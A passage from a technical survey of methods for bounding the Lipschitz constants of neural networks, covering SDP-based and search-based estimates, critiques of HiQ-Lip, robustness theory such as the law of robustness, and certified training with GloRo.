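These tests show that the methods can run on deep networks, but they give less evidence of how tight the bounds are. Xu and Sivaranjani report the bounds relative to the product bound, and L and the FGL constant are unknown for most of these networks. The deep networks also had random weights. The trained networks in the study had only three layers, of 100 to 400 units. All the SDP-based methods, including ECLipsE-Fast, gave very similar bounds on these trained networks, so Xu and Sivaranjani recommend ECLipsE-Fast for shallow networks.

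Zi Wang and co-workers took another approach to scaling in *On the scalability and memory efficiency of semidefinite programs* (2024). Their method, LipDiff, restates the SDP as a problem about eigenvalues, reduces its memory use, and runs in standard machine-learning software such as PyTorch.

LipDiff gave loose bounds in Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison, despite running on two large graphics processors. It finished on all the 50-layer networks, but its bounds there were 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the product bound. Even on moderately sized networks, its bounds were up to 100 times the product bound, which takes almost no time to compute. Xu and Sivaranjani developed a competing method and do not explain the result, so it may reflect their settings as well as LipDiff itself.

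*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extends the layer-by-layer approach to more types of network. It treats a network as a system that changes over time, with layer k giving the change at time k, and bounds the constant recursively using tools from control theory. The method covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, and pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values. ECLipsE, by contrast, has to unroll a convolution into a large, fully connected layer first.

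### Bringing the biases back in

None of the methods above uses the biases, so none of them can give a bound below the FGL constant. The slope inequality removes the biases in its first step, when it replaces two inputs with their difference. A model that keeps two copies of the network, one for each input, can retain the biases. In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler proposed a method of this kind in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. Kuang and colleagues describe it as an exponential-time, SDP-based algorithm that reduces some of the looseness caused by biases, dead units and poorly scaled weights. LipSDP, by contrast, has a polynomial worst-case running time.

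## What do fast estimates without a proof tell us?

Proving a good upper bound can take minutes or hours, and on very wide networks the solver may not finish. Faster programs search for bad cases and report the worst one they find. The result can be close to the FGL constant, but the search does not prove that no worse case exists.

### Searched patterns and sampled inputs

The FGL constant is the maximum gradient norm over activation patterns, so the norm for any single pattern is a lower bound on it. That norm may be above or below L. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−1 − x), where L is 1, a search returns 2 if it finds the pattern with both units on and 0 if it stops at the pattern with both units off. The number alone doesn't show which side of L it is on, so it is not a certified bound on L.

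A gradient computed at an actual input is more informative, because its norm is always a lower bound on L (provided the input is not at a kink). This gives the order

largest sampled gradient ≤ L ≤ FGL ≤ proven upper bound.

CLEVER extrapolates beyond the largest sampled gradient, so its estimate of the constant is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

How close a sampled slope comes to L depends heavily on the search method, even with two inputs. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman trained a 10-layer network with two inputs and searched for its steepest slope. Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting worse points, found a slope of 5.77. The steepest slope at the data points was 10.04, and the steepest on a fine grid was 17.1. A grid is impossible with 784 inputs, so only the less reliable methods can be used on image classifiers.

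### SeqLip

Virmaux and Scaman also proposed SeqLip, which lowers the product bound by searching for the worst slopes one hidden layer at a time. It uses the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ of a weight matrix M. U and V only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the factors by which M stretches different directions. The largest is the spectral norm.

The calculation has three steps:

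1. Split the Σ of each inner weight matrix into two equal factors, Σ^½ × Σ^½. Give one to the hidden layer before the matrix and the other to the hidden layer after it. The first and last weight matrices have only one neighbouring hidden layer, which receives the whole Σ.
2. For each hidden layer, find the slopes between 0 and 1 that maximise the norm of the product around it. For an inner layer, this product is Σ^½Vᵀ diag(σ) UΣ^½, where σ holds the slopes, Vᵀ comes from the next weight matrix and U from the previous one.
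3. Multiply the maxima.

With nine hidden layers of 20 units, the split replaces one search over 2¹⁸⁰ patterns with nine searches over about a million patterns each. If every search is exact, the result is an upper bound on the FGL constant, and for a network with one hidden layer it equals the constant.

The improvement over the product bound is larger when the most amplified directions of neighbouring matrices are poorly aligned, because the slopes can switch coordinates off but cannot rotate one direction into the other. Virmaux and Scaman prove that for two random directions in a high-dimensional space, the slopes can achieve an overlap of at most about 1/π. In the ideal case, each hidden layer lowers the bound by a factor of π, so four hidden layers lower it by a factor of about 97.

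For layers with more than about 20 units, they replaced the exact search with a greedy one that repeatedly adjusts the slopes to increase the norm. For very large layers, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can only lower the result, so Greedy SeqLip no longer guarantees an upper bound. Latorre and colleagues therefore rule it out for certification.

The greedy search worked well where an exact answer was available. On the 10-layer network with two inputs, it gave 2,463.36, compared with 2,463.44 for exact SeqLip and 19,248.2 for the product bound. But the steepest slope on the grid was 17.1, so SeqLip was about 144 times too high, assuming the grid came close to L. Nearly all of that error comes from splitting the network and treating the slopes as free, so a better search would not remove it.

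On AlexNet, Greedy SeqLip gave an estimate of 5.45 × 10⁶, compared with 3.62 × 10⁷ from the product bound. This was a notable improvement for a network of that size in 2018, but Virmaux and Scaman could not say whether either figure was close to the true constant. The result is now mainly of historical interest because later layer-by-layer methods such as ECLipsE give proven bounds.

Even the product bound can contain an unproven step. Virmaux and Scaman compute the spectral norm of a matrix M with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM and rescales it to length 1, then returns ‖Mv‖. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. If v starts with equal coordinates, the method gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. The result approaches the spectral norm from below, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an upper-bound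 estimate. The shortfall is usually tiny after enough steps, but a strict certificate has to allow for it.

### HiQ-Lip and the change from 0 to −1

HiQ-Lip, which He and Xiao proposed in 2025, searches for the worst pattern of a two-layer network under ℓ∞ changes. They designed it for an Ising machine, a device that looks for the combination of signs with the lowest energy, where the energy is a weighted sum of products of two signs. With A defined as before, one row per input and one column per hidden unit, the energy is

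H = −Σ Aᵢⱼsᵢtⱼ, summed over all inputs i and hidden units j,

where every sᵢ and tⱼ is 1 or −1. The estimate is −H, so a lower energy means a larger estimate. The largest possible estimate is the maximum of ‖At‖₁ over all sign vectors t, which is the ∞→1 norm of A.

This is not quite the FGL constant, because a hidden unit that is off should contribute 0, and here it contributes −1 times its column. The ∞→1 norm is at least the FGL constant and at most twice as large:

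- Every vector of zeros and ones lies inside the cube whose corners are the sign vectors. The norm ‖Ay‖₁ is a convex function of y, so its maximum over the cube is at a corner. The ∞→1 norm is therefore at least the FGL constant.
- Every sign vector t equals p − m, where p has a 1 wherever t is 1, m has a 1 wherever t is −1, and all other entries are 0. So ‖At‖₁ ≤ ‖Ap‖₁ + ‖Am‖₁, and each term on the right is at most the FGL constant.

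Both extremes occur. The FGL constant and the ∞→1 norm are equal when A has no negative entries. For |x|, the columns of A are 1 and −1, so the FGL constant is 1 and the ∞→1 norm is 2. The earlier network 2·ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂) falls between these extremes. Its columns are (4, 4) and (2, −4), and its ℓ∞-FGL is 8. Subtracting the second column from the first gives (2, 8), so the ∞→1 norm is 10.

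An exact solution of HiQ-Lip's problem would therefore be a valid upper bound on the FGL constant. It would equal the FGL constant if He and Xiao had included the conversion that Wang and colleagues use, which has one extra sign and a factor of ½ and adds only one node.

### Fitting the problem onto 100 qubits

The Ising problem needs one sign for every input and every hidden unit, so a network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units needs 1,040 signs. He and Xiao assume a device with about 100 qubits, each of which represents one sign. They treat the signs as nodes of a graph, with Aᵢⱼ as the weight of the edge between input i and hidden unit j, and shrink the graph before solving the problem.

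The algorithm decides which nodes to merge by placing them at random on a sphere and moving them so that nodes joined by large positive weights end up close together. It then pairs the closest nodes, merges each pair and adds up the weights of their edges. Each round roughly halves the number of nodes, so four rounds reduce 1,040 to 65.

Merged nodes must share a sign, which rules out some solutions. In the example with columns (4, 4) and (2, −4), merging the two hidden units forces t₁ = t₂, which lowers the maximum from 10 to 6.

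Refinement tries to recover the loss by undoing the merges one round at a time. Each restored node starts with the sign of the merged node it was part of. The algorithm scores each node by how changing its sign would affect the energy and selects as many high-scoring nodes as the device can hold. It then solves for their signs while the others stay fixed. It accepts a new solution only if the energy falls, and stops after several attempts without a significant improvement. In the example, letting t₂ change independently can raise the estimate from 6 to 10, but refinement is not guaranteed to reach the maximum on a large network.

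### Results for two-layer networks

He and Xiao trained their own MNIST networks and estimated the constant for the score of the digit 8:

| Hidden units | HiQ-Lip | GeoLIP | Sampled | Exact FGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127.96 | 121.86 | 112.04 | 112.04 |
| 16 | 186.09 | 186.05 | 176.74 | 176.76 |
| 64 | 278.40 | 275.67 | 232.89 | not computed |
| 128 | 329.33 | 338.20 | 272.94 | not computed |
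| 256 | 448.89 | 449.60 | 333.99 | not computed |

HiQ-Lip's estimates are close to GeoLIP's proven bounds, but they differ by 5% at 8 units, although He and Xiao state that the difference is below 3%. At 256 units, HiQ-Lip took 44.79 seconds and GeoLIP took 99.24 seconds. At 8 units, their times were almost equal.

These times say little about quantum hardware, because He and Xiao simulated the quantum part on an ordinary computer, using software from the company QBoson. The comparison is therefore between two conventional programs, only one of which provides a proof. (The figures come from the first version of the paper, from March 2025. The later conference version has a co-author from QBoson.)

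For the two smallest networks, HiQ-Lip's estimates are 14% and 5% above the exact FGL constant. The excess must come from using −1 in place of 0, because a search cannot return more than the maximum of the problem it is given. He and Xiao, however, consider the excess normal for an upper-bound method.

### Does HiQ-Lip give upper bounds?

He and Xiao call their method heuristic, but they also claim a strict theoretical upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof, in an appendix, follows the energy H through merging, solving and refinement, and concludes that

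min H ≤ H of the HiQ-Lip solution.

Any search that tries to minimise H returns a value no lower than min H. The estimate is the negative of that value, so it is at most −min H, which is the ∞→1 norm. A certificate needs a proof that the estimate is at least L, but this proof gives only an upper limit on the estimate.

In the two-unit example, min H is −10. A search that stops at H = −6 satisfies the inequality in the appendix, since −6 is greater than −10, and returns an estimate of 6. The network's true constant is 8, so every radius computed from this estimate would be a third too large.

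The gap between the FGL constant and the ∞→1 norm may often compensate for an imperfect search, as it did at 8 and 16 units. But the gap depends on the weights and can be zero.

The table also shows that the estimates add little when a proven bound is available. For the three smallest networks, HiQ-Lip's value is above GeoLIP's, so it is a valid upper bound, but GeoLIP's is tighter. For the two largest, HiQ-Lip's value is below GeoLIP's and has not been proven to be above L. For the largest network, HiQ-Lip's estimate of 448.89 proves only that the FGL constant is at least half that, or about 224, which is weaker than the lower bound of 333.99 already found by sampling.

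### Scaling factors for deeper networks

For deeper networks, He and Xiao split the network into pairs of layers, estimate an ∞→1 norm for each pair and multiply the results. A variant called MP A then divides the product by 2^(d−2), where d is the number of weight matrices. He and Xiao attribute this factor to Latorre and colleagues. But in Latorre and colleagues' formula, each factor of ½ is part of a slope written as (s + 1)/2, which goes from 0 to 1 as s goes from −1 to 1. He and Xiao keep the factor of ½ but omit the "+ 1".

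As a result, MP A can fall below L even if every norm is exact. For example, the network ReLU(ReLU(x)) has three weights, all equal to 1, and a true constant of 1. Both norms are 1, so MP A gives ½.

MP A's estimates for networks with four and five layers were several times higher than GeoLIP's, so He and Xiao introduced MP B, which divides by a further d^(d−3). They offer no proof for this change, only the intuition that a product overstates the combined effect of many layers and the observation that an earlier paper had used a more compact coefficient. For a chain of five weights equal to 1, MP B gives 1/200, although L is 1.

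| Layers | MP A | MP B | GeoLIP | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 477.47 | 477.47 | 465.11 | 331.12 |
| 4 | 3,246.37 | 1,093.05 | 923.13 | 454.73 |
| 5 | 26,132.45 | 1,513.34 | 1,462.58 | 547.11 |

MP B's agreement with GeoLIP is weak evidence, since He and Xiao chose the coefficient after seeing that MP A didn't match GeoLIP, and tested it on one network of each depth. The columns also don't fit the stated formula, which makes MP A 4 times MP B at four layers and 25 times at five. The reported ratios are 3.0 and 17.3, which may be because the two columns come from separate runs of a randomised search. Applying the formula to the MP A values gives about 812 and 1,045 for MP B, both well below GeoLIP's bounds.

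The estimates took 6.46 seconds for three layers, compared with 784.69 seconds for GeoLIP. But a user who needs GeoLIP to choose the scaling factor does not save that time.

### When a fast estimate is useful

A lower bound helps show how tight a proven upper bound is. Latorre and colleagues made this comparison for an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, after removing 95% of its weights. The largest gradient norm among 50,000 random inputs was 84.2, and LiPopt-4 gave a proven upper bound of 88.3. L and the FGL constant must both lie between these values, so the proven bound is at most 5% too high. The product bound, 691.5, is about eight times as large as either constant.

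A large gap is harder to interpret. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, adapted LipSDP to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Their proven upper bound was about 1% above the best lower bound they found for short sequences, and about 30% above it for long ones. Either bound could be loose enough to cause the wider gap. Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn against relying on statistical estimates alone.

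Estimates can also help to compare models, if the same search is run on each. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) studies classifiers that label many noisy copies of an input and return the most common answer. To explain why measured robustness often far exceeds the proven radius, the paper uses gradient ascent to estimate local constants within 0.15 of an input and compares them with product bounds for several models and noise levels. Small differences between estimates mean little, because a search may happen to do better on one model than on another.

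Finally, unlike a proven bound, a search can show where a function is steep. Sampling records the input that produced each gradient, and an attack can start from that input. For an activation pattern found by search, linear programming must first check that some input produces it (as in LipBaB). If one does, the pattern's gradient norm is a proven lower bound on L.

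## Does a small global constant make a classifier robust?

Dividing all of a network's class scores by 100 makes L, the FGL constant and the product bound 100 times smaller, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the predictions and certified radii stay the same. Comparing two classifiers' constants therefore shows which is more robust only if their outputs are on the same scale or the comparison includes the margins.

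Suppose network A's score difference has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a typical margin of 5, while network B's has a constant of 1 and a typical margin of 0.2. B's constant is a tenth of A's, but its certified radius is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for A. Dividing A's scores by 10 lowers its constant to 1, the same as B's, and its margin to 0.5, which is still 2.5 times B's.

Bounds that are not equally tight can reverse the order of the certified radii. If the best proven bound for A is 30 instead of 10, A's certified radius falls to 0.17, below B's, even though A has not changed.

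### Networks with a constant of 1

Many researchers fix the output scale by building networks whose constant cannot exceed 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) argues that these networks can still classify well, despite the common objection that they are too limited. If an ordinary network g has constant L, then g/L has constant 1 and exactly the same decision boundary. According to the paper, the objection does hold for regression, where the output has to match given numbers.

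They also prove that a function with a constant of 1 can separate any two classes that lie a positive distance apart, however intricate the boundary. Its score can be the signed distance to the boundary, as in the construction by Leino and colleagues, and the certified radius then equals the true distance. A network with a constant of at most 1 can approximate this function closely enough to classify every input correctly if its activation functions sort values instead of setting negative ones to zero, as ReLU does.

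Béthune and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images, so a constant of 1 does not stop a network from memorising random labels. The constant only limits how quickly the scores can change, so a boundary that winds closely between the training images leaves them with small margins.

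### How the loss trades accuracy against margin

What a network with a fixed constant learns depends heavily on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the usual cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + e^(−τ y f(x))),

where f(x) is the score and τ is a temperature, normally 1. The prediction is the sign of f(x). When f has a constant of 1, the certified radius is |f(x)|.

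Suppose training can produce either of two classifiers for ten images. Classifier C gets all ten right, each with a radius of 0.1. Classifier D gets nine right and one wrong, each with a radius of 1. At τ = 1, the average loss is 0.64 for C and 0.41 for D, so training favours D, which is less accurate. At τ = 100, the losses are about 0.00005 for C and 10 for D, so training favours C.

Béthune and colleagues argue that the default temperature, τ = 1, partly caused the poor accuracy others had reported for constrained networks. With a well-chosen temperature, a small constrained network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When τ is close to zero, training maximises the average of y f(x), which counts the radius of a misclassified input as negative. For some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every classifier that maximises this average is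 wrong almost half the time.

The scale of an ordinary network's outputs is not fixed. For example, suppose the function f(x) = λx classifies the inputs −1 and 1, labelled −1 and 1. The loss approaches zero only as λ grows without limit, so training keeps raising L. The boundary stays at 0, however, and both certified radii stay at 1. Béthune and colleagues prove that L goes to infinity whenever training drives the cross-entropy loss to zero on data with at least two classes. A rise in the constant during training therefore does not prove that the classifier is becoming more fragile.

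Changing the constraint during training has a different effect from rescaling the finished network. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) studied calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. When they multiplied the scores of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, calibration was best at a factor of about 1.85. When they trained separate networks with different constants, it was best at a constant of about 32. The two numbers would agree if a looser constraint only multiplied the scores. They attribute the difference mainly to accuracy, since the network with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than the one with 32.

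With the loss held fixed, the constraint on the Lipschitz constant affects what the network learns, with a low value favouring robustness and a high value favouring accuracy. But a certified classifier does not need a small constant. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) proposes a loss whose scale includes the constant, so that training can target a margin width measured in the input space.

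### Do accuracy and smoothness conflict?

Methods that make networks more robust usually lower their accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and co-workers constructed a data distribution in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes, and suggested that the trade-off might be unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes overlap in this distribution but not in standard image datasets.

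They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. The table leaves out a few duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
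| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size, so attacks of the usual size on two images from different classes can never produce the same image. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier then exists. If the classes are at least 2r apart, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

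and predict the class with the smallest value. At a data point, the value is 0 for the true class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so the true class stays smallest.

This function, which Yang and colleagues present as locally Lipschitz, is also globally Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, the distance to a set never changes faster than the input does, so each fᵢ has a constant of at most 1/r everywhere. The difference between two of these functions has a constant of at most 2/r and a margin of at least 2, which certifies a radius of r.

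The theorem does not provide a way to find such a classifier for new images. Its formula uses every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only some of them. A test image may be as far from the training images of its own class as from those of other classes. Separation also does not show that the labels follow a learnable pattern, because random points in a high-dimensional space are usually far apart regardless of their labels.

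### Smaller constants in trained networks

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with several methods. They estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant by searching for the steepest change within the attack radius of each test image, then averaging the results. They measured accuracy under only one standard attack, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

| Dataset | Training method | Estimated local constant | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
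|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 8.84 | 99.31% | 97.21% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 2.87 | 97.54% | 93.68% |

Adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples, and TRADES adds a term that rewards local smoothness (the table shows its strongest setting). The least smooth network on CIFAR-10 was also the least robust. But the gradient penalty and adversarial training gave almost equal constants, although one network was twice as accurate under attack as the other. On MNIST, the network with the smaller constant was less robust. The estimates leave out the margins, which may explain the last two results.

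Poor generalisation accounts for much of the shortfall on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the TRADES figure from 48.58% to 52.32%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not the task itself. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

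### The law of robustness

A small constant can also require a large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that, under certain conditions, a model with p parameters that fits n data points in d dimensions must have an ℓ2 constant of at least the order of

√(nd/p).

The output scale is fixed here, because the model has to match labels between −1 and 1 and squared error measures the fit. The theorem has four main conditions:

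- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. A function with a small Lipschitz constant then stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify, when scaled to have length about 1.
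- The labels contain noise, with average variance σ², that no function of the input can predict.
- The model's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some amount η, which means that it has fitted part of the noise.

The full bound also contains the factor η/σ and some logarithmic terms.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of 1 and −1. A function that fits them must be far from its average on a large share of the points. By isoperimetry, the probability that one fixed function with constant L does this on n random points is roughly e^(−nd/L²). With N candidate functions, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most N times as large, so success is unlikely unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves like a collection with ln N of about p, apart from logarithmic factors, so a model that fits the labels is likely to need L of at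 least about √(nd/p).

For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, the root is 28 if the model has one parameter per image, and falls to 1 at 47 million parameters. These numbers show how the constant scales, but they are not usable bounds for a particular network. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version that multiplies the root by η/512, which reduces the 28 to less than 0.06.

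Real images may not satisfy the isoperimetry condition either. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, remove this condition for inputs of bounded size, but their bound is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. Peter keeps the original rate under a weaker form of the condition, if the model does not have too many parameters for the number of data points.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST by Madry and co-workers, though they called the comparison highly speculative. If the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law suggests that a smooth fit needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 × 10⁶. But the experiments measured robustness to ℓ∞ changes on test images, whereas the law concerns the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant and the fit to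 training data.

### Why the two results are compatible

Yang and colleagues prove that a smooth, accurate function exists, but they do not limit how many parameters it needs. Bubeck and Sellke prove that small models cannot represent such a function if it must also fit the noise. For n data points with d coordinates each, they show that about nd parameters are enough by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each point. This means storing the points and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier also has to store its examples, so it does not violate Bubeck and Sellke's law.

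The two theorems also make different assumptions about labels. When classes are separated, the input determines the label, whereas the law requires labels that remain partly random given the input. Without this noise, a small model can be smooth and fit the data perfectly. For example, if every label equals the input's first coordinate, the function f(x) = x₁ fits any number of data points with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

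The law also does not contradict the network that memorised random labels with a constant of 1, because a classifier needs only the correct sign and its scores can be tiny. If a function with constant L outputs 1 and −1 at the data points, dividing it by L gives a constant of 1 and scores of size 1/L. The lower bound on L then limits the certified radius of the rescaled classifier to at most order √(p/(nd)).

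Peter describes a version by von Berg and co-workers that avoids the scale problem by limiting the average distance to the decision boundary. Peter also cites models studied by Bombari and co-workers that are not robust at any size, so enough parameters do not guarantee robustness.

### Typical sensitivity

L does not measure how common steep places are. The sum of bumps is an extreme case. It is steep near the training points, but a random new point on a high-dimensional sphere almost always falls outside every bump, where the function is flat, so its average gradient is tiny. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, which is why their law has to use the supremum.

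The gap between typical and worst-case sensitivity also depends on the norm. For the random zero-bias networks that Dirksen and colleagues studied, the gradient at one fixed input gives nearly the right ℓ2 constant, but it gives far too small a value for ℓ1, which measures the total change over all coordinates. The dual norm for ℓ1 is the gradient's largest coordinate in absolute value. With 784 inputs, this would typically be between 3 and 4, while the ℓ1 constant is of order √784 = 28.

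Even within one classifier, an input with a larger margin may not be farther from the decision boundary, because the classifier's slope varies across inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports correlations of up to 0.86 between margin and distance to the boundary in robustly trained models, but notes that Lipschitz continuity does not guarantee this relationship.

### Rotations and wrong predictions

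Some image changes that a person would barely notice are large in every norm discussed here. If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 28 pixels tall, moves one pixel sideways on a black background, 56 pixels switch between black and white. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the maximum possible, and an ℓ2 size of 7.5. A small rotation moves edges in the same way, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 offers no protection against it. Yang and colleagues warn that norm-based changes cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

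The constant also does not measure whether predictions are correct. A classifier that labels every scan "healthy" has a constant of 0, and no change to the input can alter its output. If 95% of the scans are healthy, even its certified accuracy is 95% at every radius, although it misses every sick patient. Yang and colleagues similarly note that accuracy averaged over all classes can hide errors on rare ones, and they recommend maintaining accuracy on each class separately.

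## Can networks be trained to have a small global constant?

Researchers have trained image classifiers whose proven global bounds are small enough to certify many predictions. They often use the product bound, which can be thousands of times too large on an ordinary network. Including the bound in training makes the function less steep and also changes the weights so that the bound is closer to the true constant.

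### How a penalty tightens a bound

A linear network with two inputs shows the second effect. Its first weight matrix multiplies the coordinates by 10 and 1, and its second multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Together they leave every input unchanged, so L is 1, but the product bound is 10 × 1 = 10. If the first matrix multiplies by 2 and 1 instead, and the second by 0.5 and 1, the function stays the same and the bound falls to 2. When all four numbers are 1, the bound equals L.

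Kuang and colleagues prove that if the square weight matrices of a network of any depth multiply to the identity, the smallest possible product bound is 1, and the bound equals 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Training that penalises the bound can therefore lower it to the true Lipschitz constant without changing the function.

They expect something similar in non-linear networks with more parameters than the task needs, because such networks usually have many ways to represent nearly the same function. The theorem covers only linear networks. The product bound of a ReLU network that computes |x| cannot be less than 2, so a penalty strong enough to push the bound lower has to change the function.

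### GloRo training

Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo, trains a classifier together with its abstention score y⊥, which depends on upper bounds K on the Lipschitz constants of the class scores. Suppose the correct class scores 3, the only other class scores 1, and the required radius ε is 0.3. If both bounds are 2, the abstention score is 1 + (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 2.2, which is below 3, so the classifier answers. If both bounds are 5, the abstention score is 4, which is above 3, so the classifier abstains.

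"Abstain" is never the correct label in the training data, so the standard cross-entropy loss penalises it. Gradient descent on this loss can avoid the penalty by widening the margin or lowering the Lipschitz bounds. A variant of the loss has two terms, one for accuracy and one for the difference between the predictions with and without the option to abstain. A weight on the second term sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

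The bounds are products of spectral norms, which Leino and colleagues compute with the power method. To save time, they start each calculation from the vector from the previous training step and run only a few iterations. The resulting estimate may be slightly too low during training, but this doesn't affect the final guarantee, because they run the method to convergence once training ends.

An earlier method by Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained with global bounds, raising the score of every wrong class by an amount proportional to the constant. GloRo instead adds a single score, set by the strongest competing class, so it does not penalise the network for decision boundaries far from the input.

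Leino and colleagues checked how tight the bounds were by searching for the steepest slopes of trained networks, both over all inputs and within ε of each test image. These searches give lower bounds on the global and local constants, respectively.

| Dataset | Training | Upper bound on L | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 1.58) | Ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
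| MNIST (ε = 1.58) | GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the upper bound was about 11,000 times the steepest slope found in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times in the GloRo network. Rescaling a network's scores doesn't affect this ratio, so the improvement cannot come from smaller outputs alone. The search may have missed steeper inputs in the ordinary network, which would explain part of its gap. The GloRo figures are less uncertain, because that network's L must lie between 11.0 and 15.8.

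Even an exact value of L would improve the certificates only moderately. If L were as low as 11.0, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise from about 58% to 64%. Local bounds could raise it more, since the average slope near the test images was about a quarter of the global bound.

### GloRo's certified accuracy and speed

The next table compares GloRo with two other methods that give deterministic guarantees: KW, by Wong and colleagues, and BCP, by Lee and colleagues, which uses local Lipschitz bounds. The last column shows randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and 36/255 is about 0.14.

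| Dataset and radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, GloRo | Certified, GloRo | Certified, better of KW and BCP | Certified, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 47.9% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 16.9% |

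GloRo certified more images than BCP on every test, although a global bound can never be smaller than the best local one. Leino and colleagues suggest that the global bound provides a better training objective. GloRo also benefited from its activation function, which sorts inputs in pairs, while KW and BCP used ReLU. With ReLU, GloRo still matched or exceeded both.

Training for this guarantee reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, GloRo was 8.7 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training. A standard attack failed on 69.2% of the test images, and GloRo certified 58.4%. The network may also be robust on the 10.8% where the attack failed but GloRo gave no certificate, or a stronger attack may succeed on them.

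GloRo certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. BCP took 5.8 seconds, KW took 42 minutes, and randomised smoothing took more than 10 hours because it can need 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each pass through the training data took about 6.9 seconds with GloRo, compared with 47.5 for BCP and 1.8 for ordinary training, but GloRo needed 800 passes, four times as many as BCP.

### What a product bound prevents ReLU networks from learning

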